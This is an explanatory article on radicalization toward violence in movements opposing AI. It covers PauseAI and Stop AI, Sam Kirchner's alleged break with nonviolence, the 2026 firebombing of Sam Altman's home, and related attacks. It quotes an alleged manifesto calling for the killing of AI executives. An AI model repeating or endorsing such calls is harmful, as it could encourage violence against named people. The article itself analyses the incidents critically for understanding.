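# Radicalization toward Violence in Movements against AI

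## Who are the groups opposing AI, and what does radicalization mean?

Movements against artificial intelligence (AI) are loose networks of people who campaign to slow, stop or ban the building of more powerful AI systems. Most of the organized groups formed in 2023 or later. Their members march, lobby legislators and sometimes block office doors, and the best-known groups forbid violence. Radicalization toward violence is the process by which people come to believe that violence for a cause is justified, or come to threaten, prepare or commit it. Two events connect these movements to radicalization. In November 2025, Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, reportedly renounced nonviolence. In April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, with a firebomb. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, with attempted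 murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

### The extinction argument

The activists at the center of this subject fear extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Their argument is roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than any one human across all domains. Once AI can design new AI better than the best human researchers can, it could improve itself repeatedly and soon become a superintelligence, far more capable than all of humanity combined. Nobody can prove by experiment that such a system would never have a goal that leads to human extinction, much as humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct, and nobody could switch it off afterwards. Stop AI adds that no harm is done if AGI arrives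 later than activists feared, but that the mistake of expecting it too late could not be undone.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* overstates their agreement by presenting the protest group's view as the scientific consensus. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI and who puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 5 percent, with a wide spread on either side. A critic in the online thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* complains that the group copies climate activism without the scientific agreement that climate activists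 can cite.

The belief that AI is dangerous is far too common, even outside the protest groups, to mark anyone as an extremist. IBTimes UK's *Three AI Titans, One Terrifying Warning* (2026) reported that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all warned in September 2026 that AI was moving too fast, and that President Trump rejected a slowdown. In a US poll released with the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on AI risk and had an interest in that result, but the belief would still be common if the true figure were much lower.

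### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group took its name from an open letter the Future of Life Institute published that March, and the institute is now its largest single funder, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group says it has a presence in more than 15 countries, has thousands of supporters and volunteers, and has spent about $600,000 since 2023. Its largest protest drew 300 people in London. That is a small turnout for a cause whose supporters think everyone's life is at stake, and some of them blame a lack of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls such groups very underfunded and says the window for slowing AI is probably short.

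PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, until people know how to build it safely and under democratic control. Members may use AI, and the group uses it to translate its website. PauseAI uses only legal tactics. Under its code of conduct, anyone who joins a protest pledges to avoid physical and verbal aggression, comply with all applicable laws and report threatening behavior. A clause called "Action over doom" also commits protesters to talk about solutions.

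PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and previously worked in animal welfare. It works through media appearances, local volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying, and would accept strong regulation as a second-best result. Like PauseAI, it has a rule against lawbreaking. By September 2026, PauseAI had withdrawn its endorsement of the US leadership, chiefly over Elmore's public attacks on the character of people who work at or defend AI companies.

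Stop AI began with a disagreement about breaking the law. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." The two launched Stop AI in 2024, and neither is still a member. It seems to be by far the smallest of the three groups. Goldman mentions five co-leaders in April 2026, and the group's best-known actions each involved a handful of people.

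Stop AI demands more than PauseAI does. In a proposal from the founders' time, it argues that no experiment could ever show a superintelligence to be safe forever, so governments should permanently ban AGI and destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The proposal would first outlaw neural networks trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about what GPT-4 took. The limit would then drop to 10¹² operations, ten trillion times lower, which would ban nearly every neural network now in use. Stop AI accepts the damage this could do, writing that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction."

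Stop AI's methods are disruptive but nonviolent. Drawing on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on civil resistance, the group hoped to bring 3.5 percent of the population into peaceful protest. It also suggested that a small group could stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organizer explains that members planned to go to trial and plead necessity, the defense that someone broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If the defense succeeded, they might be free to continue the barricades.

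Several members have been arrested or jailed so far. Police arrested three of them at OpenAI's doors in February 2025, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. On August 14, 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term for helping to chain and lock the company's doors. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes Kaufmyn as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. That can only be true if it means serving a sentence, because Reichstadter had already spent time in a San Francisco jail in December 2025, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

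Stop AI considers smashing a window to be violence, according to an AI safety advocate from outside the group, writing in *You can't trust violence*. The writer assumes that PauseAI agrees, but says this makes no difference because PauseAI rejects all illegal acts. PauseAI US rejects them too. On paper, then, all three groups rule out sabotage, and they differ mainly in whether members may break the law peacefully.

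### Extinction activists, data-center opponents and anti-technology extremists

News reports tend to put everyone who objects to AI under one label. Transformer had to amend its guide within days to clarify that not all the groups in it oppose all AI, and PauseAI supporters objected in the comments, saying they are mostly techno-optimists.

Opposition to data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers, is mainly local. Residents object to the environmental and social harms of a particular site, and may have no opinion about superintelligence. Transformer cites a report by Data Center Watch, which tracks such campaigns, that found a "sharp escalation" in the second quarter of 2025, with local activists increasingly coordinating. Most of this opposition has been nonviolent, according to *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026). Its membership overlaps with that of groups focused on extinction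 risk, such as PauseAI. A PauseAI organizer estimates in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI. When data centers come up, organizers try to steer the conversation back to extinction.

Anti-technology extremism is the view that technology as a system must be destroyed, by violence if necessary. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, has done the most to define it. Its adherents regard technology as a single "megamachine" with humans as cogs, so they see no point in regulating one part of it. In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) finds the idea among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists who claim to fight on behalf of wild nature, and eco-fascists who think technology cuts a race off from its land. These groups would normally be enemies, but they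 all expect an imminent apocalypse, want to hasten the collapse of industrial civilization, prefer to act without leaders, and draw on the writings of Theodore Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber.

Lubrano sorts the fears behind resistance to technology into three perceived threats:

- **Material:** technology takes away people's livelihoods. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, are the classic example.
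- **Ontological:** technology damages people's sense of who they are and their ties to each other and to nature. An example is the anarchist fear of a "prison-society" in which machines watch and manage everyone.
- **Existential:** technology endangers humanity's survival. Extinction risk from AI belongs here.

One person can hold all these fears at once. Stop AI's proposal warns of mass unemployment, of a world where people "can't feel useful", and of extinction. AI may be unusual in how easily it combines these fears, and Lubrano thinks this is partly why it has become a main target for extremists.

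The typology describes what people fear and does not separate peaceful groups from violent ones. Lubrano places the violent current in the existential category, which also includes PauseAI. Both expect catastrophe soon, but they disagree about whether politics can still prevent it. PauseAI and Stop AI make demands of governments, while anti-technology extremists have given up on reform. A group can also want to dismantle the whole technological system without supporting violence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to do so by legal and nonviolent means.

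Some cases are hard to classify. Lubrano treats the attack on Altman's home as a step in the escalation of anti-technology violence, while the advocate in *You can't trust violence* calls it the first violent incident in the name of AI safety. The label determines which movement has to answer for the attack. Observers also disagree about how belief relates to action. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who follows PauseAI and Stop AI critically, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom", and that such talk can radicalize young, anxious followers. Lubrano argues, however, that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

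### Two pyramids

In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko modeled radicalization as two pyramids, one of opinion and one of action, each wide at the bottom and narrow at the top.

The base of the opinion pyramid is people who do not care about the cause. Sympathizers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence, are the next level, followed by people who do justify violence and, at the tip, those who feel a personal moral duty to commit it. The base of the action pyramid is people who do nothing for the cause. Activists, who act legally, are the next level, followed by radicals, who break the law, and finally terrorists, who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and their level in one does not determine their level in the other.

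Kaufmyn's case shows how much radicalization of opinion and radicalization of action can differ. Kaufmyn belongs to a group that rejects violence outright, but the model puts Kaufmyn near the top of the action pyramid because chaining a door is illegal. A higher threshold is more useful for the AI case. Radicalization of opinion then means coming to believe that violence for a cause is justified, and radicalization of action means coming to threaten, prepare or commit it. By that standard, Kaufmyn is not radicalized in either sense.

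The opposite, holding radical ideas without acting on them, is much more common. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that about 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. The figure is rough and comes from research on jihadist terrorism, so it may not apply to AI, but the reasons people don't act are general. An attack is far riskier than holding an opinion, because the attacker can be imprisoned or killed, and it requires an opportunity and some competence. Most people also have a strong aversion to hurting anyone, and they have families and jobs they would lose. Someone who thinks violence is justified in principle can still doubt that it would work or leave it to somebody else.

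A lawful outlet may also keep some people from turning to violence. PauseAI argues in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the alternative to organized, peaceful movements is isolated and desperate individuals acting alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's co-leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do." Both have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and it directly contradicts Weiss-Blatt's.

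Some people with few or no radical opinions also join in violence, out of loyalty to a friend, for status or excitement, or to settle a personal score. So the strength of a person's beliefs is a poor predictor of whether they will carry out an attack.

### From protest to violence

"Direct action" can mean almost any of the acts discussed here, so they need to be defined separately. Protest is lawful public pressure, such as a march or a petition. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking whose participants accept arrest. Openness matters because someone who blocks a door and waits for the police is appealing to the public, while someone who cuts a cable at night and runs is trying to impose a result.

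People disagree about whether property damage counts as violence. *You can't trust violence* treats harm to people as different and more serious, but still counts forceful attacks on property as violence because the public will see them that way, they can escalate when someone defends the property, and a fire set in an empty building can still hurt someone. Its definition excludes graffiti, which involves no force. Attacks on equipment can also affect people. Lubrano reports that early in 2026 a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity.

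A threat is a declared intent to harm someone. It counts as radicalization of action even if it is never carried out, because it frightens its targets and can shut down a workplace. Violence against persons is the use of force to injure or kill. A single episode can involve several of these acts. Goldman reports that Moreno-Gama is alleged to have firebombed Altman's home, tried to break OpenAI's glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn the building.

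PauseAI defines nonviolence more broadly than most. In its case against the leadership of PauseAI US, it argued that attacking people's character is incompatible with a fundamental commitment to nonviolence. Commenters quote and dispute this argument under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. One called it absurd to treat such attacks as a kind of violence, because people need to judge each other's character to cooperate. A rule that treats both a cruel post and a firebomb as breaches of nonviolence makes it harder to notice when someone moves from one to the other, though a protest group may have good reasons to ban personal attacks.

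## What happened inside Stop AI in November 2025?

Sam Kirchner, 27, disappeared from his home in West Oakland on or just before November 21, 2025. Earlier that week he had allegedly punched Stop AI's new leader and said he was finished with nonviolence. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the day his colleagues found him gone. Kirchner has never publicly given his side, so nearly everything known about his split with the group comes from the people he fell out with.

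### Kirchner's path to Stop AI

Kirchner had been an electrical engineering technician and a neuroscience student before moving from Seattle to the Bay Area. He delivered food for DoorDash and spent four months in a homeless shelter, according to Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. At first he organized under the name No AGI. On February 12, 2024, No AGI and PauseAI US protested together outside OpenAI. PauseAI US later said it had refused to let Kirchner and Reichstadter use tactics such as chaining the doors and blocking people from leaving. Nothing in its statement suggests that either man was asking to use violence at the time.

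Stop AI's founders began using blockades soon after they started the group. One of the group's event pages lists three in the fall of 2024, one of the road outside OpenAI and two of an entrance. The page gives a trial date of January 6, 2025, with a correct prediction that the trial would be delayed. Kirchner was still awaiting trial when he disappeared in November 2025.

In an October 2024 podcast, Kirchner said activists didn't care about their criminal records because everyone might soon be dead. A post promoting the episode quoted him as saying, "I'm willing to DIE for this." He wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. The host deleted the episode after Kirchner disappeared, but Weiss-Blatt had kept a copy. These statements are extreme, but they are weak evidence of violent intent. People who practice civil disobedience often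 say they would die for their cause, and Kirchner wanted the courts to punish the executives.

Kirchner also publicly pledged nonviolence many times, and friends say they believed him. Stop AI required the pledge of all its members. Its website called nonviolent resistance "the only answer", and the group did not allow even jokes about violence.

Kirchner's best-documented protest fits the pledge. On Saturday, February 22, 2025, Stop AI members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters, which was closed, and sat down in front of them. Kirchner used a bullhorn to invite onlookers to join "this act of civil disobedience," according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police offered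 to let the protest continue if everyone moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but the protesters refused.

Accounts differ on whether police arrested Kirchner that day. Some later coverage refers to his February arrest. But FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests, and Techdirt names three people detained in the police van, none of them Kirchner. Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn did face trespassing and other misdemeanor charges over the group's protests.

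### A new leader and a softer message

Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, joined Stop AI in June 2025 and moved into a house with the other three core members, none of whom had a day job. In an October interview for KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026), Hall said they argued and fought, partly because they were under so much stress and partly because they agreed on little beyond their main goal.

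UnHerd reports that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August after internal disputes, but according to Goldman, the group later posted that it had removed him. With his departure, Kirchner lost the co-founder who had shared his enthusiasm for direct action, though the two remained co-defendants.

On October 28, members elected Hall as leader. Hall thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down," and under him the group began to talk about other harms from AI as well as extinction. Kirchner preferred the older message, which focused on extinction. KALW recorded him at a protest that fall, shouting that anyone guilty of trying to build superintelligence should be tried for "the attempted murder of everybody on Earth."

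Stop AI was getting more attention than ever. On November 3, a member of its legal defense team walked onstage during a public interview with Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena to testify at the activists' trial. This made national news, and less than two weeks later Kirchner broke with the group.

### The week of November 16

On Sunday, November 16, the group met to plan a demonstration. Hall and Kaufmyn say Kirchner objected to the wording of some of its messages, became so upset that the meeting fell apart, and left saying he would go ahead with his own idea. That evening he allegedly demanded access to Stop AI's money. Hall refused, and says Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault but went with Hall to the hospital, where staff checked him for a concussion. Hall later showed a reporter the discharge form.

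According to Hall, Kirchner was apologetic on Monday morning but exasperated by the movement's slow progress. He no longer thought nonviolence was working, and said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." UnHerd puts the apology after this remark. The order matters because someone who says this while apologizing the morning after a fight probably means it more than someone who says it in a rage. But Hall is the only person known to have heard the remark.

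Members called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do, and Hall and Kaufmyn say nothing came of the call. The group then dealt with the matter privately. According to Stop AI's statement of November 22, Kirchner accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. Members were still in touch with him on Thursday evening.

Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, November 21, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. The group says it expelled him. He was due at a press conference on the courthouse steps at 8 a.m., before a hearing in the blockade case. The press release quoted him calling it a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI. He didn't appear at the hearing, and the judge issued a bench warrant for his arrest. The court moved the trial to December 5, according to *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025),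 and later to the end of January.

Colleagues who went to Kirchner's home that day found the door open. His phone and laptop were on the bed, and his bicycle and camping gear were gone. The colleagues called the police again and warned several AI companies.

That day OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside, as WIRED first reported. In an internal message, the company said that a man from Stop AI had expressed interest in physically harming staff, and it included three photographs of him. It told employees to take off their badges when they left and to avoid wearing clothes with its logo.

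### What was the quarrel about?

Stop AI's public statement mentions only a dispute over money, in which Kirchner assaulted a member who refused him access to funds. Goldman describes an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. UnHerd traces the quarrel to his frustration with the group's softer message. These accounts can all be true of different moments in the same two days, and Hall and Kaufmyn's detailed account puts them in a plausible order. In their account, Kirchner lost an argument about messaging, then tried to get money to act alone, and renounced nonviolence only after that failed. He may have started losing faith in nonviolence earlier.

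Both witnesses had a stake in the dispute. Hall was the alleged victim and had just won the leadership, and Kaufmyn was on Hall's side of the argument over messaging. The hospital form supports the claim that Hall was hurt, but it can't show what the two men said to each other.

Why Kirchner wanted the money is unknown. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that he had asked to buy a weapon with it. In its statement, Stop AI said only that Hall feared, based on Kirchner's behavior and remarks, that Kirchner might obtain a weapon and use it against AI company employees.

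### Did he threaten OpenAI?

The published accounts of a threat range from a colleague's worry to a plan for murder.

| Account | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Stop AI's statement, November 22 | Hall feared that Kirchner might get a weapon. The group knew of no specific threat. |
| OpenAI's internal message, in WIRED | He had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to employees. |
| Police radio, in WIRED | He might have bought weapons and meant to target other OpenAI sites. |
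| Callers to police, quoted in Techdirt from the San Francisco Standard | He threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people." |

These four pieces of evidence may all come from the same few people. Stop AI members were calling the police and the companies that day. The emergency call that WIRED describes came just before 11 a.m., after Kirchner should have been in court. The police radio and OpenAI's message could therefore both be summaries of what his colleagues said. City Journal said it was unclear whether the man in the emergency call was Kirchner. He probably was, because WIRED reports that the police broadcast named a man who had announced hours earlier that he was no longer part of Stop AI.

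What the callers said is harder to reconcile with Stop AI's statement. If a caller told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people, the group should have known of a threat by the next day. Perhaps he said something violent in anger that members did not regard as a specific threat. The wording may also have become more severe as it passed from caller to dispatcher to officer. Without recordings of the calls, nobody outside the police can tell which explanation is right.

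No published account identifies anyone who saw Kirchner with a weapon or received a threat from him directly. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff on the day that there was "no indication of active threat activity." In early December, police were still warning that he could be armed and dangerous, which was a reasonable precaution because he was missing and his friends had reported him. But the only warrant KQED mentions is for the missed hearing. City Journal treated the worst version of events as fact when it called him "an actual would-be assassin."

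### How dangerous did his colleagues think he was?

After the alleged assault, they were worried enough to call the police, but by Thursday they did not think he posed an immediate threat or had any means of getting a weapon. The empty apartment alarmed them again. On Saturday, Stop AI said he might be a danger "to himself or others" and told him that, as far as it knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from."

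Some of them feared for his safety at least as much as they feared him. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, wrote, "I hope he's alive." Kaufmyn suspected that he was camping somewhere, and the missing gear supports this. He left his phone and laptop behind, which suggests that he did not want anyone to reach him, but he could have been planning something, hiding from the police or in despair.

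### The strains his colleagues described

Kirchner's friends thought he was overwhelmed by the belief that superhuman AI was close and would almost certainly kill everyone. "He had the weight of the world on his shoulders," Kaufmyn told a reporter. Ellen said he had gone through a mental health crisis, and asked other activists to stop predicting that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. But his co-defendants believed much the same thing. On the morning he disappeared, Kaufmyn told reporters at the courthouse that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, and that she was willing to go to jail. The belief may have worn Kirchner down, but it can't by itself explain why he, unlike Kaufmyn, gave up on nonviolence.

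Other strains were more personal. Kirchner often said that AI might kill his sister, and Kaufmyn told UnHerd that he had become increasingly frantic about it. Kaufmyn's account is probably more than hindsight, since Kirchner had earlier told a local magazine that AI scientists' work was "putting my family at risk."

He had also lost influence in a group he had helped to found. Hall thought the turn away from gloomy messaging made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared." If Kirchner believed that only the starkest warning could save his sister, he may have taken a dispute over wording as a decision to let her die. That is a guess, but it would explain why an argument over a demonstration upset him so much.

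Of the strains on the group, despair at slow progress has the best evidence, because Hall described it before the crisis. In the October interview with KALW, he said the subject could be "very scary and very depressing" when activists saw no immediate progress, and that others in the group, whom he did not name, expressed their loss of hope as frustration or despair.

Several people had noticed that something was wrong. One fellow activist, who had become deeply depressed while campaigning against nuclear weapons as a young woman, sometimes urged Kirchner to tone it down and take a breath. Kaufmyn could tell that Kirchner was depressed and wanted to help, but found him "very guarded." These are friends' impressions, and none of them reported a medical diagnosis. Ellen, who had known of friction in the group, wrote afterwards that he had not expected Kirchner to go so far.

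### Still missing

Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the group. Around the start of Kaufmyn's trial that year, nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn asked him over the livestream of a press conference to get in touch. In July, *A leader of the anti-AI movement has disappeared* (Kahan, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, still described him as missing. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that he has been found or has attacked anyone.

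Fear of punishment for the blockades seems a poor explanation for such a long absence, since Kaufmyn received only a week in jail for the February protest. But if Kirchner returned, he would also have to answer for the missed hearing and perhaps for the alleged assault, in a city whose police had warned that he might be armed.

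## What attacks and threats have been linked to fear of AI?

The firebombing of Sam Altman's home on April 10, 2026 is the only known attack whose suspect allegedly wrote that AI was about to cause human extinction. News reports and researchers often group it with other incidents from the same months. The evidence of motive for those other incidents ranges from a claim of responsibility to none, and most seem to have been about data centers, surveillance or war.

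### The attack on Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, lived in a suburb of Houston. His lawyer told the court that he had attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal history. Prosecutors say he spent weeks preparing, then drove to San Francisco with a gun, ammunition and a list of targets. He checked into a hotel there on April 6, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

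Before dawn on April 10, he allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. It landed on top of a metal gate and started a small fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Guards told investigators he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside," OPB reported. Police arrested him there. No one was injured at either place.

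The attack came days after The New Yorker published a long investigation that discussed some people's concerns about Altman. If prosecutors are right that the attacker spent weeks planning it, the planning began before the article was published.

In June, Maxwell reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who they thought might be Moreno-Gama's co-conspirator. She had phoned the hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call is weak evidence, since a friend or relative could have made it without knowing why he was in the city. No public report appears to link any group to the attack.

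### The charges

San Francisco's district attorney filed eight counts over the house and three over the headquarters. The most serious are two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. The others include arson of the gate, several offenses involving the firebomb, and attempted arson of an occupied building, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). The state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life in prison.

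Federal prosecutors added charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years. Federal law can treat a firebomb as a firearm.

Neither set of charges includes a terrorism charge. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials. The federal press release, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), includes that condition, but some news coverage left it out and quoted Missakian as if prosecutors had already decided.

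The attempted murder counts require proof under California law that the attacker meant to kill. Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best," according to PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*. The small fire on a gate could support that view, but a clumsy attempt to kill would still be attempted murder. The prosecution's best evidence of intent is probably what Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote.

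### "Your Last Warning"

Police say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document with his name on it, titled "Your Last Warning." In it he allegedly discussed "our impending extinction," called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed what he believed were their names and addresses. He also allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman, asked others to join him, and wrote that he "must lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill.

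The document ended with a letter to Altman. If Altman survived "by some miracle," Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. On the day of the attack, Moreno-Gama emailed a version of the document to representatives of his former college in Texas. Investigators also found earlier online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

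If the document is authentic, it is very strong evidence of motive. Police found it on the suspect, he had sent a copy to people who knew him, and it is consistent with his earlier writing. But the public has seen only the passages that prosecutors chose to quote, and a defense lawyer might quote others.

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had also called for "Luigi'ing" tech executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Lubrano concludes that Mangione's case influenced the attack on Altman. One remark can't prove that, but a list of individual executives suggests that Moreno-Gama had a similar killing in mind. He may have cared about AI because he feared extinction, and may have targeted a person rather than, say, a data center because of Mangione's example.

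### His connection to PauseAI

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's forum on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack. PauseAI says that he had no role in the group and posted 34 messages, fewer than two a month on average. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous." PauseAI had a strong incentive to play down the connection, but Discord could have contradicted a false account of his posts. After his arrest, Discord banned him for "off-platform behavior," which suggests that the company was reacting to the alleged attack and not to his posts.

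Whether he counts as a member of the movement depends on the definition. He had evidently found its arguments and spent some time among people who shared them, but nobody has reported that he organized a protest, held a position or planned anything with other activists. Blaming PauseAI would require evidence that the forum made him more willing to use violence. The 34 messages, as PauseAI describes them, don't show that it did, or that it restrained him.

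### Psychosis and belief

Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was mentally ill. Ward said at an early hearing that Moreno-Gama is autistic. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on May 5, and Ward told reporters that he had acted out of "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm," according to the Associated Press (2026). Ward also described him as a kind, hard-working person who had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. That advocacy is hard to reconcile with the "Luigi'ing" remark, unless Moreno-Gama was joking or his views had changed.

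At a bail hearing later that month, Ward said that Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack. He had received more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, complained that the defense had blacked out most of the doctor's report before handing it over. Ward replied that the prosecution was not yet entitled to more.

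Ward asked Judge Kenneth Wine to release Moreno-Gama or set bail at $10,000, but Wine refused, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but cited the lengthy planning and said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently."

By July, the court had heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis, which supported his lawyers' claim that he was ill and could qualify him for diversion. Under diversion, a California judge can suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. His lawyers said they were not seeking it for now. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), they said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment.

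The attack could easily be both ideological and a product of illness. Moreno-Gama's interest in AI risk seems to go back at least to 2024, when he joined the forum, so it probably did not begin with the crisis his lawyers describe. The illness may have convinced him that he personally had to act, while his beliefs about AI determined whom he blamed. That is a guess, and it could be wrong if he was already ill in 2024. The weeks of planning don't rule out psychosis, because people with psychosis can plan. The talk of a divine sign could reflect a delusion, but it could also be ordinary religious language, since his lawyers say he has strong support from his church and many religious people talk about signs from God.

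At the July hearing, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, where prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of what happened at that hearing, or of a trial or verdict, and the charges remain allegations.

### Gunfire two days later

In the early hours of April 12, police responded to possible gunshots in Altman's neighborhood. They learned that a car carrying two people had driven past a residence around that time. The San Francisco Standard reported that the car had stopped near Altman's property and that someone had fired from the passenger window. Officers traced the car, seized three guns from a home and arrested two people, aged 25 and 23. The incident looked like a copycat attack because it came two days after the firebomb.

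There is no public evidence that the shooting had anything to do with AI. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) mentions neither Altman nor a motive. Police booked the pair for negligent discharge of a firearm, although California has a separate, more serious offense for shooting at an occupied home. OpenAI, which had good reason to take any threat to Altman seriously, told Fox News that the incident was unrelated and that nothing indicated his home was the target. The shooting should not count as anti-AI violence unless new evidence appears.

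### The shooting in Indianapolis

On April 6, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center in his district. Gibson woke up after midnight to find the damage and a note under the doormat with the words "No Data Centers."

The note is good evidence of motive because it was at the scene and states a grievance about an issue that Gibson had taken a public position on. It doesn't identify the shooter, and someone with a private grudge could have left it to mislead the police, but the simplest explanation is that the shooter opposed the data center.

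The note has no reference to superintelligence, though, and someone who shoots at a councilman over a building might have done the same over a waste incinerator. The case belongs in a record of violence connected with AI, but it is not evidence that predictions of extinction lead to violence.

### Threats to staff

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 on threats to staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Threats are harder to classify than attacks. Someone who threatens an AI company's employee might fear that AI will cause human extinction, but might also have lost a job, object to the company's military work or be fixated on a particular person. A threat is evidence of that fear only if the sender gives it as the reason or has expressed it elsewhere.

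The threats that researchers find online are mostly about concerns other than human extinction. The Soufan Center (2026), a nonprofit that studies security threats, reported in May that the most common type was physical sabotage of data centers, and that the main grievances were about the economy, the environment and quality of life. People also complained that companies and governments were indifferent to what AI does to human life, and that nobody had consulted the public. Extinction activists make these last two complaints too, so an angry post about undemocratic AI companies could come from them or from people with other grievances.

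### Attacks in Europe

Several attacks in Europe targeted AI or the infrastructure it uses. In November 2025, an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data center in Meudon, France. The attackers accused its owner, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, claiming it worked with companies whose AI was used in the war in Gaza and in border control. In April 2026, anarchists used incendiary devices at a technology center under construction in Pisa, Italy, and at electrical facilities supplying arms factories in central France. They said they were protesting the links between technology, research and war.

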